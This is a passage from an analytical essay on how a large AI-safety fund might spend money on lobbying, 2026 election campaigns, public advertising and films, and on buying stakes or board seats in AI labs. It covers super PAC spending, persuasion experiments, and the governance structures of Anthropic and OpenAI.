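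The fund can make a bigger difference to what a law says than to whether one passes. A company may sincerely want national rules and still prefer low fines, auditors it chooses and an end to stricter state laws. OpenAI and Meta have opposed separate state rules as a patchwork, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. In PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says companies lobby both to deter regulation and to win government support. If the fund's lobbyists raised the chance of independent audits from 20% to 35%, they would achieve far more than by joining a general call for a law.

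The fund should also be ready for the labs to change their minds. OpenAI opposed parts of SB 53 a year before it asked for national rules, and a company could change its position again once a bill threatens a product. A public promise to support a specific clause, such as audits by people the company can't dismiss, is more useful than agreement that regulation is necessary.

### How lobbying can backfire

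Large donations can make a bill look like one donor's project. The Washington Examiner has already portrayed Encode's and the Secure AI Project's work in Republican states as a left-wing campaign, and pointed to their overlapping lobbyists and undisclosed funding. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode for messages, including some about SB 53. Encode's lawyer called this intimidation, while OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding the group. The fund could avoid some of this suspicion by publishing its lobbying grants, and it should expect small grantees to need money for lawyers.

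The suspicion gets stronger if the fund holds Anthropic shares. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to win rules that would hurt its competitors. A fund that would profit from such rules would struggle to rebut that accusation. Selling the shares would remove the conflict. If the fund keeps them, it should at least give the money to organisations that set their own positions and sometimes oppose Anthropic.

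A dominant donor can narrow the debate even without a financial conflict of interest. If one fund pays most of the field's lobbyists, they may all promote the bill it prefers and keep quiet about the bill's flaws. The fund could instead pay for a few groups that favour different approaches, such as licensing the largest models or imposing strict liability for harm. Legislators would hear more arguments, but the campaign would be less united.

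Badly designed rules are a risk even when everyone acts in good faith. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations will miss a dangerous model if developers learn to train one with fewer operations. Strict rules in one country might also slow its more careful labs while less careful ones elsewhere catch up. Dickens thinks legislators can correct weak laws later, and found in a brief review of past regulation that weak rules led to stronger ones more often than not. But Dickens also found counterexamples, and legislators who have just passed an AI law may feel they have dealt with the problem.

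Dickens also worries less than many others that advocacy will backfire, because peaceful protests tend to raise public support, though this is only indirect evidence about lobbying. A clearer danger is that telling politicians how powerful AI will become encourages them to build it faster, which Dickens thinks has already happened. Lobbyists can reduce this danger by arguing for specific safeguards without predicting that AI will bring military or economic supremacy.

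Drafting bills carries less risk than most other lobbying and costs little. Twenty lawyers and engineers at $400,000 each would cost $8 million a year. They could write the text, test the definitions on experts from several labs, and have bills ready when an accident makes legislators want to act. The fund could start with drafting and the defence of existing state laws, and expand towards $75 million a year only if its grantees' clauses begin to appear in bills. Comparing successive drafts would show which clauses survived but not who deserved the credit, which interviews with legislative staff could help establish.

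## Elections and public campaigns

Lobbyists have to work with whoever wins elections, but a donor can also try to change who wins or what voters demand of the winners. Charities have to stay out of elections, but they can pay for films and advertisements about AI.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

Two rival networks of super PACs did most of the spending on AI. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million. Public First wants stricter safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that its donors include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who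 gave $1 million. Anthropic has also given millions to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that none of the money goes to elections.

Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The writer Molly White's tracker shows a total of $79 million, but it covers only House and Senate seats.

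Meta concentrated on state elections, where it planned to spend $65 million through four super PACs, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. The Texas Tribune (2026) found just over $1.2 million from a Meta-backed committee in Texas primaries, and ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project* lists $1.4 million in spending by Meta's new Republican committee up to mid-2026. These individual records show much less than $65 million, so that figure is better read as a budget than as total spending.

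Most of the money from the two big networks went into primaries. Sledge counted $50.7 million in primary spending, including $21.3 million on one race in New York. By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

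| Race | AI-related money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Over $8m against Alex Bores, over $19m for him | Bores lost, 35% to 39% |
| North Carolina, Valerie Foushee's Democratic primary | Over $1.6m for Foushee from Public First | Foushee won narrowly |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8m for Darline Graham (R) from two pro-industry committees | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
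| Florida 25th district | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) from Public First, $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) from Leading the Future | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Montana 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) from Leading the Future | Flint conceded, trailing 45.7% to 51.5% |
| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) from Public First | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

### Which results the money may have changed

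Voters elected 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates to Congress, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. If each of the 48 had an 85% chance of winning without the group's money, about 41 would be elected anyway.

The Bores race is harder to interpret. Bores, a New York assemblyman, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future tried to defeat him as a warning to other politicians. Supporters of AI safety responded by spending more than twice as much. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* points out that he was an underdog from the start. His main opponent, Micah Lasher, had the retiring congressman's endorsement and at least $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. The attacks also made Bores nationally known. He trailed by nine points in an April poll and by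 at most four in May, and he lost by four.

AI money as a whole probably didn't defeat Bores, since most of it supported him. Leading the Future's $8 million of attack advertising might have, if it lost him more votes than it gained him through publicity and extra donations, but one race isn't enough to tell.

Money is more likely to have decided Foushee's primary. She won narrowly against a progressive challenger, and $1.6 million is a lot in a House primary. She now co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. Money may also have decided the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California congressman. Guardrails Alliance, a newer super PAC that favours regulation, put $300,000 behind the challenger who beat him and spent more than $1 million against Gomez and Flint together, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

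In the general election, the national swing to the Democrats was much larger than any effect AI donors' spending could have had. Graham lost a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. Ricketts won in Nebraska, but Public First's contribution was tiny compared with the $11.9 million he got from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC.

Fairshake's history is a warning that heavy campaign spending may not decide an election. It spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, and he lost. Many people credited the money for his defeat, and Leading the Future copied the method. When Brown ran again in 2026, Fairshake spent $64 million against him, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, but he won.

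### What experiments find about persuasion

Experiments show a campaign's effect more clearly than election results do, because researchers choose at random who gets the campaign's message. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments. Their best estimate of the effect of canvassing, calls and mail on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Some early contact changed minds, but the change faded before election day.

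Advertisements do slightly better. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck showed 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign to 34,000 people in 59 experiments. On average, an advertisement moved voting intentions by about 0.7 percentage points, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. The effects of television advertising can also fade quickly. In an experiment with Rick Perry's 2006 campaign for governor of Texas, heavy advertising raised his support by several percentage points, but most of the gain was gone a week later.

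Primaries and ballot measures leave more room for persuasion because voters can't just follow their party. Kalla and Broockman did find effects there. In Oregon in 2008, Todd Rogers and Joel Middleton randomly chose which precincts would be mailed an advocacy group's voting guide, and the guide shifted votes on ballot measures by roughly 2 to 4 points. Coppock and his colleagues found little difference between primary and general election advertisements, but they studied a presidential race with famous candidates, whereas voters often know almost nothing about the candidates in a House primary. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw studied television advertising from 2000 to 2018 and found much larger effects in lower-profile races than in presidential ones.

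A two-point gain changes the winner only in a close race. It would have left Bores two points short but could have been enough for Foushee.

Issue campaigns can also have lasting effects. In Miami, Broockman and Kalla sent canvassers to hold ten-minute conversations with voters about prejudice against transgender people, and the voters' attitudes were still measurably warmer three months later. The method needs trained canvassers going door to door, so it is expensive to use on millions of voters. It also may not work as well for AI, because many people have no personal experience with the subject to draw on.

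### Why there is so little money in politics

In 1972, the economist Gordon Tullock asked why companies spend so little on politics when governments hand out so much. *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) compares the cost of campaigns for all American federal offices and many others, about $3 billion in the 1999–2000 cycle, with the almost $2 trillion the federal government spent in 2000. The paper concludes that most donors give for the satisfaction of taking part, and that contributions have little effect on how legislators vote. If a dollar reliably bought a hundred dollars' worth of policy, companies would have bid up the price long ago.

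Low returns explain part of the gap. Free-riding explains some of the rest, because everyone who gains from a good policy would rather somebody else paid for it. The problem is weaker for companies, since a few of them can collect most of the gain from a favourable rule. Protection from extinction benefits everyone, so the free-riding is about as bad as it can be. The shortage of money for AI safety candidates is therefore not good evidence that such money does little.

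The AI industry seems to have got poor returns on its own campaign spending. Leading the Future had tens of millions of dollars left in the last week of the campaign and chose not to spend most of it in close races. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But the industry was promoting an unpopular position, and a safety group might do better with the same budget.

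The cost of winning a seat depends heavily on the race. Traders on Kalshi, a prediction market, gave Bores a 10% chance of winning when Leading the Future entered the race and 31% on the day before the vote. If the $19 million spent for him produced that whole rise, which is a generous assumption, each additional seat would cost about $90 million on average. If the $1.6 million spent for Foushee raised her chance by 20 points, the equivalent figure would be $8 million.

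Comparing these prices with other uses of the fund requires more invented figures. If a member who writes AI bills raises a strong law's chance of passing by one percentage point, and the law lowers existential risk by 0.5 percentage points, electing that member averts half a basis point of risk. The cost is then $16 million per basis point in the cheap race and $180 million in the expensive one. An ally who only votes the right way might do a tenth as much, which would make each basis point cost ten times as much. The Bores figure is also too favourable because Lasher campaigned on AI safety as well, so replacing him with Bores would have changed less than replacing an opponent of regulation.

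The fund would quickly run out of inexpensive races to support. If each two-year cycle has 30 close primaries in which the candidates really differ on AI, and each can absorb $3 million, funding them all would cost $90 million, less than 1% of the fund. Spending $1 billion per cycle would be more than double Elon Musk's $445 million in 2026, and most of it would go to races where another advertisement has almost no effect.

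Winning candidates may not do what their backers want. Leading the Future's Republican arm spent more than $2 million to help elect Byron Donalds governor of Florida, and Donalds then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. A safety group should back candidates with a record on AI legislation, such as Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. Both won seats in Congress with Public First's support.

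### Do voters care enough?

Polls show broad unease about AI. In the NBC exit poll in November 2026, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. The Counterfactual cites 73% support for mandatory safety rules. But in the Yale Youth Poll in spring 2026, only 24% of voters rated AI as important, compared with 84% for the cost of living, and AI ranked near the bottom of 30 issues. Legislators can ignore a demand that voters rank this low, even if most voters support it.

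AI may have mattered more to voters by the autumn. Stan reports that they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. Several Democrats also won after campaigning against data centres. These votes show that people will act on AI when it affects their town's electricity, water or land, but not that they would choose a candidate because of the risk of losing control of a superhuman system. Blocking a data centre may also just move it to another county.

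Election victories by candidates backed by AI super PACs show little about public opinion on AI, because the ads supporting them can win votes with slogans unrelated to AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one ad that promotes a Democrat in Utah who "fought back against MAGA" and another that promotes a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior".

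### Films and advertising

A public campaign would try to turn this vague support into calls, donations and votes. The field's largest attempt so far was *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary with an Oscar-winning director and good reviews. It opened in 786 American cinemas and took $713,480, which The Counterfactual estimates was about 64,000 tickets. By the fourth day it was taking $86 per cinema. The Counterfactual also reports that *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about social media, reached 100 million households through Netflix.

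That difference in reach matters more than any likely difference in quality. Suppose a film costs $5 million and one viewer in a hundred becomes active on the issue. Each new activist then costs about $7,800 if 64,000 people watch, but $5 if 100 million do. The rate would surely fall with a less interested audience, but even at one in 10,000, each activist from the larger audience would cost only $500. A donor should therefore secure distribution before paying for production.

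Ticket sales also can't show whether a film changed what people did. The American anti-smoking campaign *Tips From Former Smokers* is a much better model. In 2012, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention spent $48 million on a three-month campaign in which former smokers described their illnesses. Researchers surveyed smokers before and after, and estimated that the campaign led 1.6 million more people to try to quit and that about 100,000 would stop for good. It therefore cost about $480 for each person who quit for good, or about $2,800 per early death averted.

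In a before-and-after comparison, changes that would have happened anyway can look like effects of the campaign. In 2013 the agency therefore ran extra advertising in randomly chosen media markets. About 39% of smokers in those markets tried to quit, compared with 35% in other markets.

Persuading people to act on AI through advertising is harder than persuading them to quit smoking, because a smoker who quits gains years of life, while someone who calls a senator about AI gets almost nothing personally. If the fund could still win committed voters for $480 each, $500 million would produce about a million of them, or roughly 2,400 in each House district. That many voters would rarely decide a general election, but they could matter in a low-turnout primary.

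One published guess, from the forum post that priced star researchers, is that awareness campaigns can usefully spend at most about $500 million a year. Its author found no American awareness campaign larger than about $80 million a year and thought that matching Coca-Cola's $4 billion advertising budget would backfire. The guess isn't based on any measurement. The Counterfactual calls for spending billions on media and movement building, arguing that film studios and advertising agencies can already spend such sums, but their ability to spend the money doesn't show how many minds the last billion would change.

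The fund could begin by spending $30 million on advertisements in a random selection of America's roughly 210 media markets. After six months, it could compare these markets with the others on calls to legislators and how highly people rank AI among other issues. It should increase spending towards $500 million only if the difference is large and lasts for months after the advertisements stop.

### Partisanship, billionaires and retaliation

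The 2026 election results have made AI a more partisan issue. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe Democrats who won by running against technology companies and now want to investigate them. Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs in close races lost. If safety becomes a Democratic cause, Republicans may oppose it by reflex, as many do with climate policy. That would make federal legislation harder to pass, because a bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate.

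The split isn't settled yet. Public First has a Republican arm and a former Republican congressman as co-leader, and it supported Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican with a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. Donalds's support for state rules suggests that some Republicans also think the issue can win votes. The fund could put half of its election money into Republican primaries for safe seats, where a national swing hardly matters. It should also keep its safety advertising separate from the fight over data centres. It would then give up some existing public anger, which The Counterfactual proposes using to unite parents, workers, environmentalists and others with grievances against AI. Such a coalition would be larger, but it might win rules on chatbots and power plants without reducing the risk of extinction.

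Opponents will also call the fund's campaign an attempt by billionaires to buy policy. In South Carolina, Graham's opponent used the industry's help against her by nicknaming her "Data Center Darline". Lasher promised in his victory speech not to take his cues from either AI company. As with lobbying, holding Anthropic shares would make the fund easier to attack.

Rich donors don't always provoke a backlash large enough to beat them. Opponents of a proposed one-off tax on California's billionaires outspent its supporters 250 to one, and the measure appeared to be heading for defeat, though the opponents only had to block a change. The fund can't entirely avoid criticism as a rich donor, but it can publish its donations, pay for messages that name AI openly, and match small gifts so that local supporters have a real share in the campaign.

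Retaliation by the AI industry could cancel much of the benefit. Supporters of AI safety gave Bores most of their money after Leading the Future attacked him, and the industry could respond to the fund in the same way, with far more money. Leading the Future has already said it will spend again in 2028. If each side adds $50 million to the same races, the extra spending may do little to change the results.

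However, attacks on candidates can drive away the industry's own donors. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, later said he wouldn't give again. The fund could further discourage attacks by publicly reserving $50 million to defend legislators of either party whom the industry targets for writing AI safety laws. If the promise works, most of the reserve will stay unspent, and legislators elsewhere will have less reason to fear being attacked as Bores was.

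## Buying a stake and a board seat in an AI company

An investor may be able to put pressure on a lab from inside, by voting against a reckless plan or by sitting on the board that has to approve it. Whether the fund could get that power depends on the terms of the deal, because a company can sell a large stake without giving the buyers any say.

### What a stake can carry

An ordinary share gives its owner a part of the company's value, and investors can negotiate everything else. Votes let shareholders elect directors and approve major changes such as a merger. A board seat is usually worth more than votes, because directors can dismiss the chief executive. Information rights let an investor see unpublished accounts and internal reports, sometimes through an observer who attends board meetings without voting. Investors can also attach conditions to their money and hold back later payments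 until the company meets a target.

Anthropic's largest partners have only some of these rights. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, but their investment contracts contain detailed conditions. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue, while Amazon has agreed to a 12% cap on its stake. The chipmaker Broadcom accepts notes in place of rent for its chips. The notes pay 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period.

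A safety-minded investor could copy these devices by releasing each payment only after independent testers had examined the lab's newest model, or by making a loan whose interest rate rises if the lab skips a test. But a lab will accept such terms only if it wants the money. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to figures Zvi quotes from the prospectus, and the whole $10 billion fund would have added less than 8% to that.

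### What earlier investors and donors got

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, granted OpenAI $30 million in a deal that gave Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, a seat on OpenAI's board. OpenAI was then only a non-profit, so it had no shares to sell. Karnofsky was one of several directors in 2019, when OpenAI created a for-profit arm and took its first $1 billion from Microsoft. He left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined that year, but Open Philanthropy had no shares that would have let it elect her or any other director.

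Tallinn led Anthropic's Series A, its first large funding round, in May 2021. *Anthropic Report* (2024), a data vendor's summary of company filings, puts the total at $124.6 million. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on Anthropic's board from 2021 to 2024.

The Series A shares later also gave their holders some power over the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that now elects most of Anthropic's directors. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes an older version of the company's charter. One way to change the trust through the charter required the agreement of holders of at least half the Series A shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares. Holders of 85% of all voting power could make changes without that agreement, although *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* notes that at least 75% of the board also had to agree. None of the five share classes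 in Anthropic's 2026 prospectus is a Series A class, so a fund that buys shares today can't acquire this veto.

FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2022, about four times as much as the whole Series A round, but got less influence. *Anthropic's S-1*, by Augment, puts FTX's stake at roughly 8%. The shares had no votes, and FTX got no board seat. Anthropic had insisted on these terms, and was lucky that it did. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and its administrators sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. If the shares had carried votes, the administrators, whose job was to raise cash for FTX's creditors, would have controlled those votes and then sold them with the shares.

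| Money | Votes | Board seat |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy to OpenAI, 2017: $30m | None, because there were no shares | One, until 2021 |
| Anthropic's Series A round, 2021: $124.6m | Yes, later including a say over changes to the trust | Muehlhauser on the board, 2021–2024 |
| FTX to Anthropic, 2022: $500m | None | None |
| Microsoft to OpenAI, by 2023: about $13bn | None over the non-profit's board | None |
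| 1% of Anthropic at its listing: $15bn | Less than 1% | None |

Funders' influence has depended little on how much money they put in. Open Philanthropy got a seat on OpenAI's board because it funded OpenAI early and OpenAI wanted to partner with it.

### OpenAI's board and the failed dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Altman. They had the legal power to do so, and no investor could outvote them. Microsoft had no board seat, but it had chips and money, and it offered jobs to OpenAI's staff. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Altman was back within five days, and Toner, who had voted to remove him, lost her board seat.

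A director's vote is therefore worth much less if the staff and the main supplier can leave together. The directors might have done better if they had given a fuller public explanation, chosen a successor whom senior staff trusted, and reached an understanding with Microsoft in advance. A fund that buys a board seat should also expect to spend time on these things.

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left the OpenAI Foundation with a 26% stake, but the Foundation appoints every director of the company, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor whom Gioino interviewed, doubts that these formal powers constrain the company much in the near term, because Altman chose the current board and nearly every Foundation director also sits on it. Paul Christiano was appointed to the Foundation's board after that interview. At OpenAI's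 March 2026 valuation, 1% of the company would cost $8.5 billion and would not let the buyer choose any directors.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Voting power | Share in the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote per share, 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
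| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google, and the Public Benefit Fund | None unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

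*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust and the founders can thus elect the whole board together. Before the listing, outside investors still chose one of the seven directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), that director was Yasmin Razavi, and the holders of voting preferred shares elected her.

The founders keep their 50.1% of the vote even if Anthropic issues more shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculates that each founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in that vote. If the founders can't reach a majority among themselves, their votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Only then could public shareholders decide a vote. Founder control starts to end once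 the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic takes back the share carrying the founders' votes after a further 450 days.

The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It has to work through the directors it elects. Its majority on the board is also recent and thin. Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that trust-appointed directors first became a majority in April 2026. One of them resigned in May, and by early October the trust had not filled the seat. That left three directors from the trust and three others. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie, so the vacancy gave the deciding vote back to the person the trust is meant to oversee.

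A donor can't buy a place on the trust. The trustees elect their successors, and the prospectus describes them as "financially disinterested", so a fund that bought Anthropic shares might disqualify its own staff from the positions with the most power over the board. The trustees include a former central banker, the head of a global health charity and the head of a national security think tank. Zvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Giving the trustees a list of qualified candidates who own no AI shares would cost almost nothing and might influence the trust more than a $10 billion stake, though the trustees wouldn't have to consider the list.

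Donated shares don't necessarily bring votes either. Rijo found two agreements in which charities that own Anthropic stock irrevocably let Dario Amodei vote their shares. If the founders give shares to the fund, the fund should check whether they want a similar agreement. According to Zvi, employees' Class E votes depend mostly on how many shares each has pledged to charity, so a pledge can give an employee more votes while the charity that receives the shares gets none. Employees lose this voting stock if they join a rival.

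### Can guardians override investors for long?

Fried and Idan Reiter argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that people appointed to protect a company's mission can hurt both the investors and the mission. In their leading example, Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel.

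According to Gioino, seven American states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in response, and Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion of market value over the following months. In 2022 Unilever overruled the directors and gave the Israeli company what they had tried to stop, permanent rights to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

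Fried thinks OpenAI repeated the pattern in 2023. The directors tried to make the company safer, but Altman ended up still in charge and the directors who worried most about safety lost their seats. Leading safety researchers later left the company.

The argument rests on very few cases. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have ever given such guardians power over investors, and Anthropic is the third. The loss at Unilever also had other causes, including a failed bid for a rival's consumer health business in January 2022. Nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if its directors had never tried to remove Altman. The cases do show that people with money at stake look for, and tend to find, a way around a guardian who costs them enough money.

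Fried prefers Anthropic's design because investors can remove the guardians. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a process that lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, though the required majority grows over time. Fried expects trustees who know this to give way before investors use that power. He offers this as reassurance to investors, but it is the main weakness for someone worried about extinction. The trust matters most when the trustees want to stop a model that would earn tens of billions of dollars, and that is also when investors would have the strongest reason to remove the trust.

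Before the listing, some people feared that an investor could buy enough shares to remove the trust, replace the managers with people who cared only about profit, and sell when the price rose. Founder control makes that much harder, but it doesn't make the trust independent. On Zvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, so it now depends on the goodwill of the managers it supervises and of staff whose wealth is in Anthropic shares.

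### The price of influence

One per cent of a $1.5 trillion company costs $15 billion. At the $83 listing price, the whole fund would have bought about 120 million shares, or two-thirds of 1%. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts Dario Amodei's holding at 245 million Class A shares. Those were worth about $20 billion, and even they don't give him control without the founders' special share. According to the prospectus, buyers of Class A stock generally can't affect the outcome of any vote. Public shareholders can still use proposals and publicity, but that is a separate question from buying control.

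The Series A investors of 2021 paid far less, buying 48.6 million shares at $2.57 each. Forge's *Anthropic stock* lists the May 2026 private round at $589.01 a share, while other reports give the last private price as a little under $59, so Anthropic appears to have split each share into ten since 2021. If every Series A share became ten listed ones, those investors bought about 486 million of today's shares, or 2.7% of the company, at $46 million for each 1%, compared with $15 billion at the listing.

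They also had a vote before the listing, when Anthropic had to ask its shareholders to approve the founders' special share, as The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported. Anyone who bought at the listing missed that vote, but an earlier investor with a large voting stake could have asked for something in return for its support, such as a guaranteed seat for a safety expert.

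If a director has a 5% chance of changing a decision, and the change would lower existential risk by 0.2 percentage points, the seat lowers the risk by an expected 0.01 percentage points, or one basis point. At $30 million, the price of Open Philanthropy's grant, the seat would be about as cost-effective as technical research, for which Sempere's median estimate is $27 million per basis point. Both figures for the director are guesses, and the OpenAI case suggests that 5% is optimistic.

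Unlike a grant, a stake is something the fund can sell later, so its cost is any loss on the shares plus the good the money could have done in the meantime. If tying up $10 billion in Anthropic stock costs the fund 2% a year, that comes to $1 billion over five years. The shares may also do very well, which is a reason to hold them for their return but doesn't give the fund any influence.

Stakes in new labs are cheaper, and the founders have more reason to negotiate. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, reportedly raised $1 billion that September at a valuation of about $5 billion, so a 10% stake would have cost about $500 million. Suppose the fund also gets a board seat, and expects to earn $100 million less on the shares than it would have elsewhere. If the seat is worth one basis point only if the lab reaches the frontier, and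 the chance of that is one in twenty, the fund pays $2 billion per basis point. At a one in four chance it pays $400 million. Few new labs have odds that good, though Anthropic might have in 2021, because its founders had led the work on OpenAI's best models.

The fund would also need lasting terms in writing. Gioino notes that neither Sutskever nor Mira Murati gave guardians power over investors when they founded their own companies. An investor's seat often disappears when a company lists its shares, so the contract should specify what replaces it. If a director works for the fund, the fund may be unable to sell its shares when it wants to after a listing, because it can't legally trade on what that director knows.

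### The limit on a foundation's business holdings

To stop private foundations from controlling companies, American tax law limits them to 20% of a company's voting stock, counting shares held by insiders such as large donors, managers and their families. The limit rises to 35% if an unrelated person has effective control of the company. A foundation that exceeds the limit owes 10% of the value of the excess shares, and 200% if it still fails to sell them.

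This limit hardly affects a purchase of Anthropic shares, since 20% of the company would cost $300 billion. It matters for new labs, because a foundation that pays $500 million for a quarter of a $2 billion lab may be over the limit. If one of its large donors owns 15% of the votes, the foundation can usually hold only 5%. It may be able to hold non-voting shares as well, so the law makes it easier for foundations to buy stakes that bring no influence.

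A foundation has longer to sell donated shares that take it over the limit, normally five years, and the tax authority can allow another five for very large gifts. A foundation may in any case keep up to 2% of a company, measured by both votes and value, which is about $30 billion of Anthropic at the listing price. These rules could matter to Anthropic's founders, who have pledged shares that come to about 7.5% of the company. Tax law can count an LLC's shares as belonging to its members, so if all seven founders gave to the same private foundation, lawyers would have to settle whether the founders' 50.1% counted toward its limit.

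The same rule covers donor-advised funds. It doesn't cover most public charities, so OpenAI's non-profit, which files its taxes as one, can own 26% of OpenAI. An LLC can own any share of a company, but its owners get no tax deduction for the money they put in.

### Does the money speed up the lab?

The main objection to buying a stake is that the fund would be paying for the race it wants to slow. The strength of this objection depends first on who sells the shares. The company gets the money if it issues new shares to the fund, but it gets nothing directly if the fund buys from another shareholder.

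Buying new shares may add less to a lab's funding than the fund pays, because other investors might have bought them instead. If the fund puts $500 million into a round and others would have supplied $400 million of it, the lab ends up with only $100 million more than it would have had. If investors want more shares than the lab is selling, the difference may be close to zero.

Buying existing shares funds the company indirectly, by raising its share price. Suppose that buying 1% of Anthropic for $15 billion raises its share price by 1%, and that the company later sells $50 billion of new stock. Anthropic would then raise an extra $500 million from the same number of new shares. That is about three cents for every dollar the fund spent, whereas buying new shares could give the company the full dollar. The higher share price would also make it cheaper to pay staff in stock.

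The same reasoning applies in reverse to selling. Christiano, who has written about divestment on his blog, weighs what a sale costs the investor against how much it holds back the company. The cost starts very small, because an investor with a well-balanced portfolio loses almost nothing from a slight change. In a standard model of investors' attitude to risk, the annual loss as a share of the portfolio is roughly

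½ × σ² × d²

where σ is how much the share price typically moves in a year and d is the part of the portfolio that the investor shifts away from the ideal. As an illustration, take σ = 40% and a $10 billion portfolio. Selling $100 million of Anthropic shares makes d 1% and costs $80,000 a year. Selling $1 billion makes d 10% and costs $8 million a year.

A small divestment is nearly free for the investor and a large one is expensive, but the effect on the company grows only in proportion to the sale. Each dollar of shares sold takes about three cents from Anthropic's next share issue, so the $100 million sale takes about $3 million and the $1 billion sale about $33 million. At the early-2026 rate, $33 million pays for about 16 hours of Anthropic's computing. A donor therefore does very little to slow Anthropic down by selling shares, and correspondingly little harm by buying them on the market.

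### Early money and Tallinn's defence

Early investments are much harder to defend this way. In 2021 Anthropic had no product and few obvious backers, and $124.6 million may have determined how quickly it could start. Tallinn has defended his investments in AI companies by arguing that his money displaces money from people who care less about safety and gives him a voice inside the companies. But in 2023, while he praised Anthropic's attention to safety, he said he wasn't sure that it, or anyone, should be building such systems.

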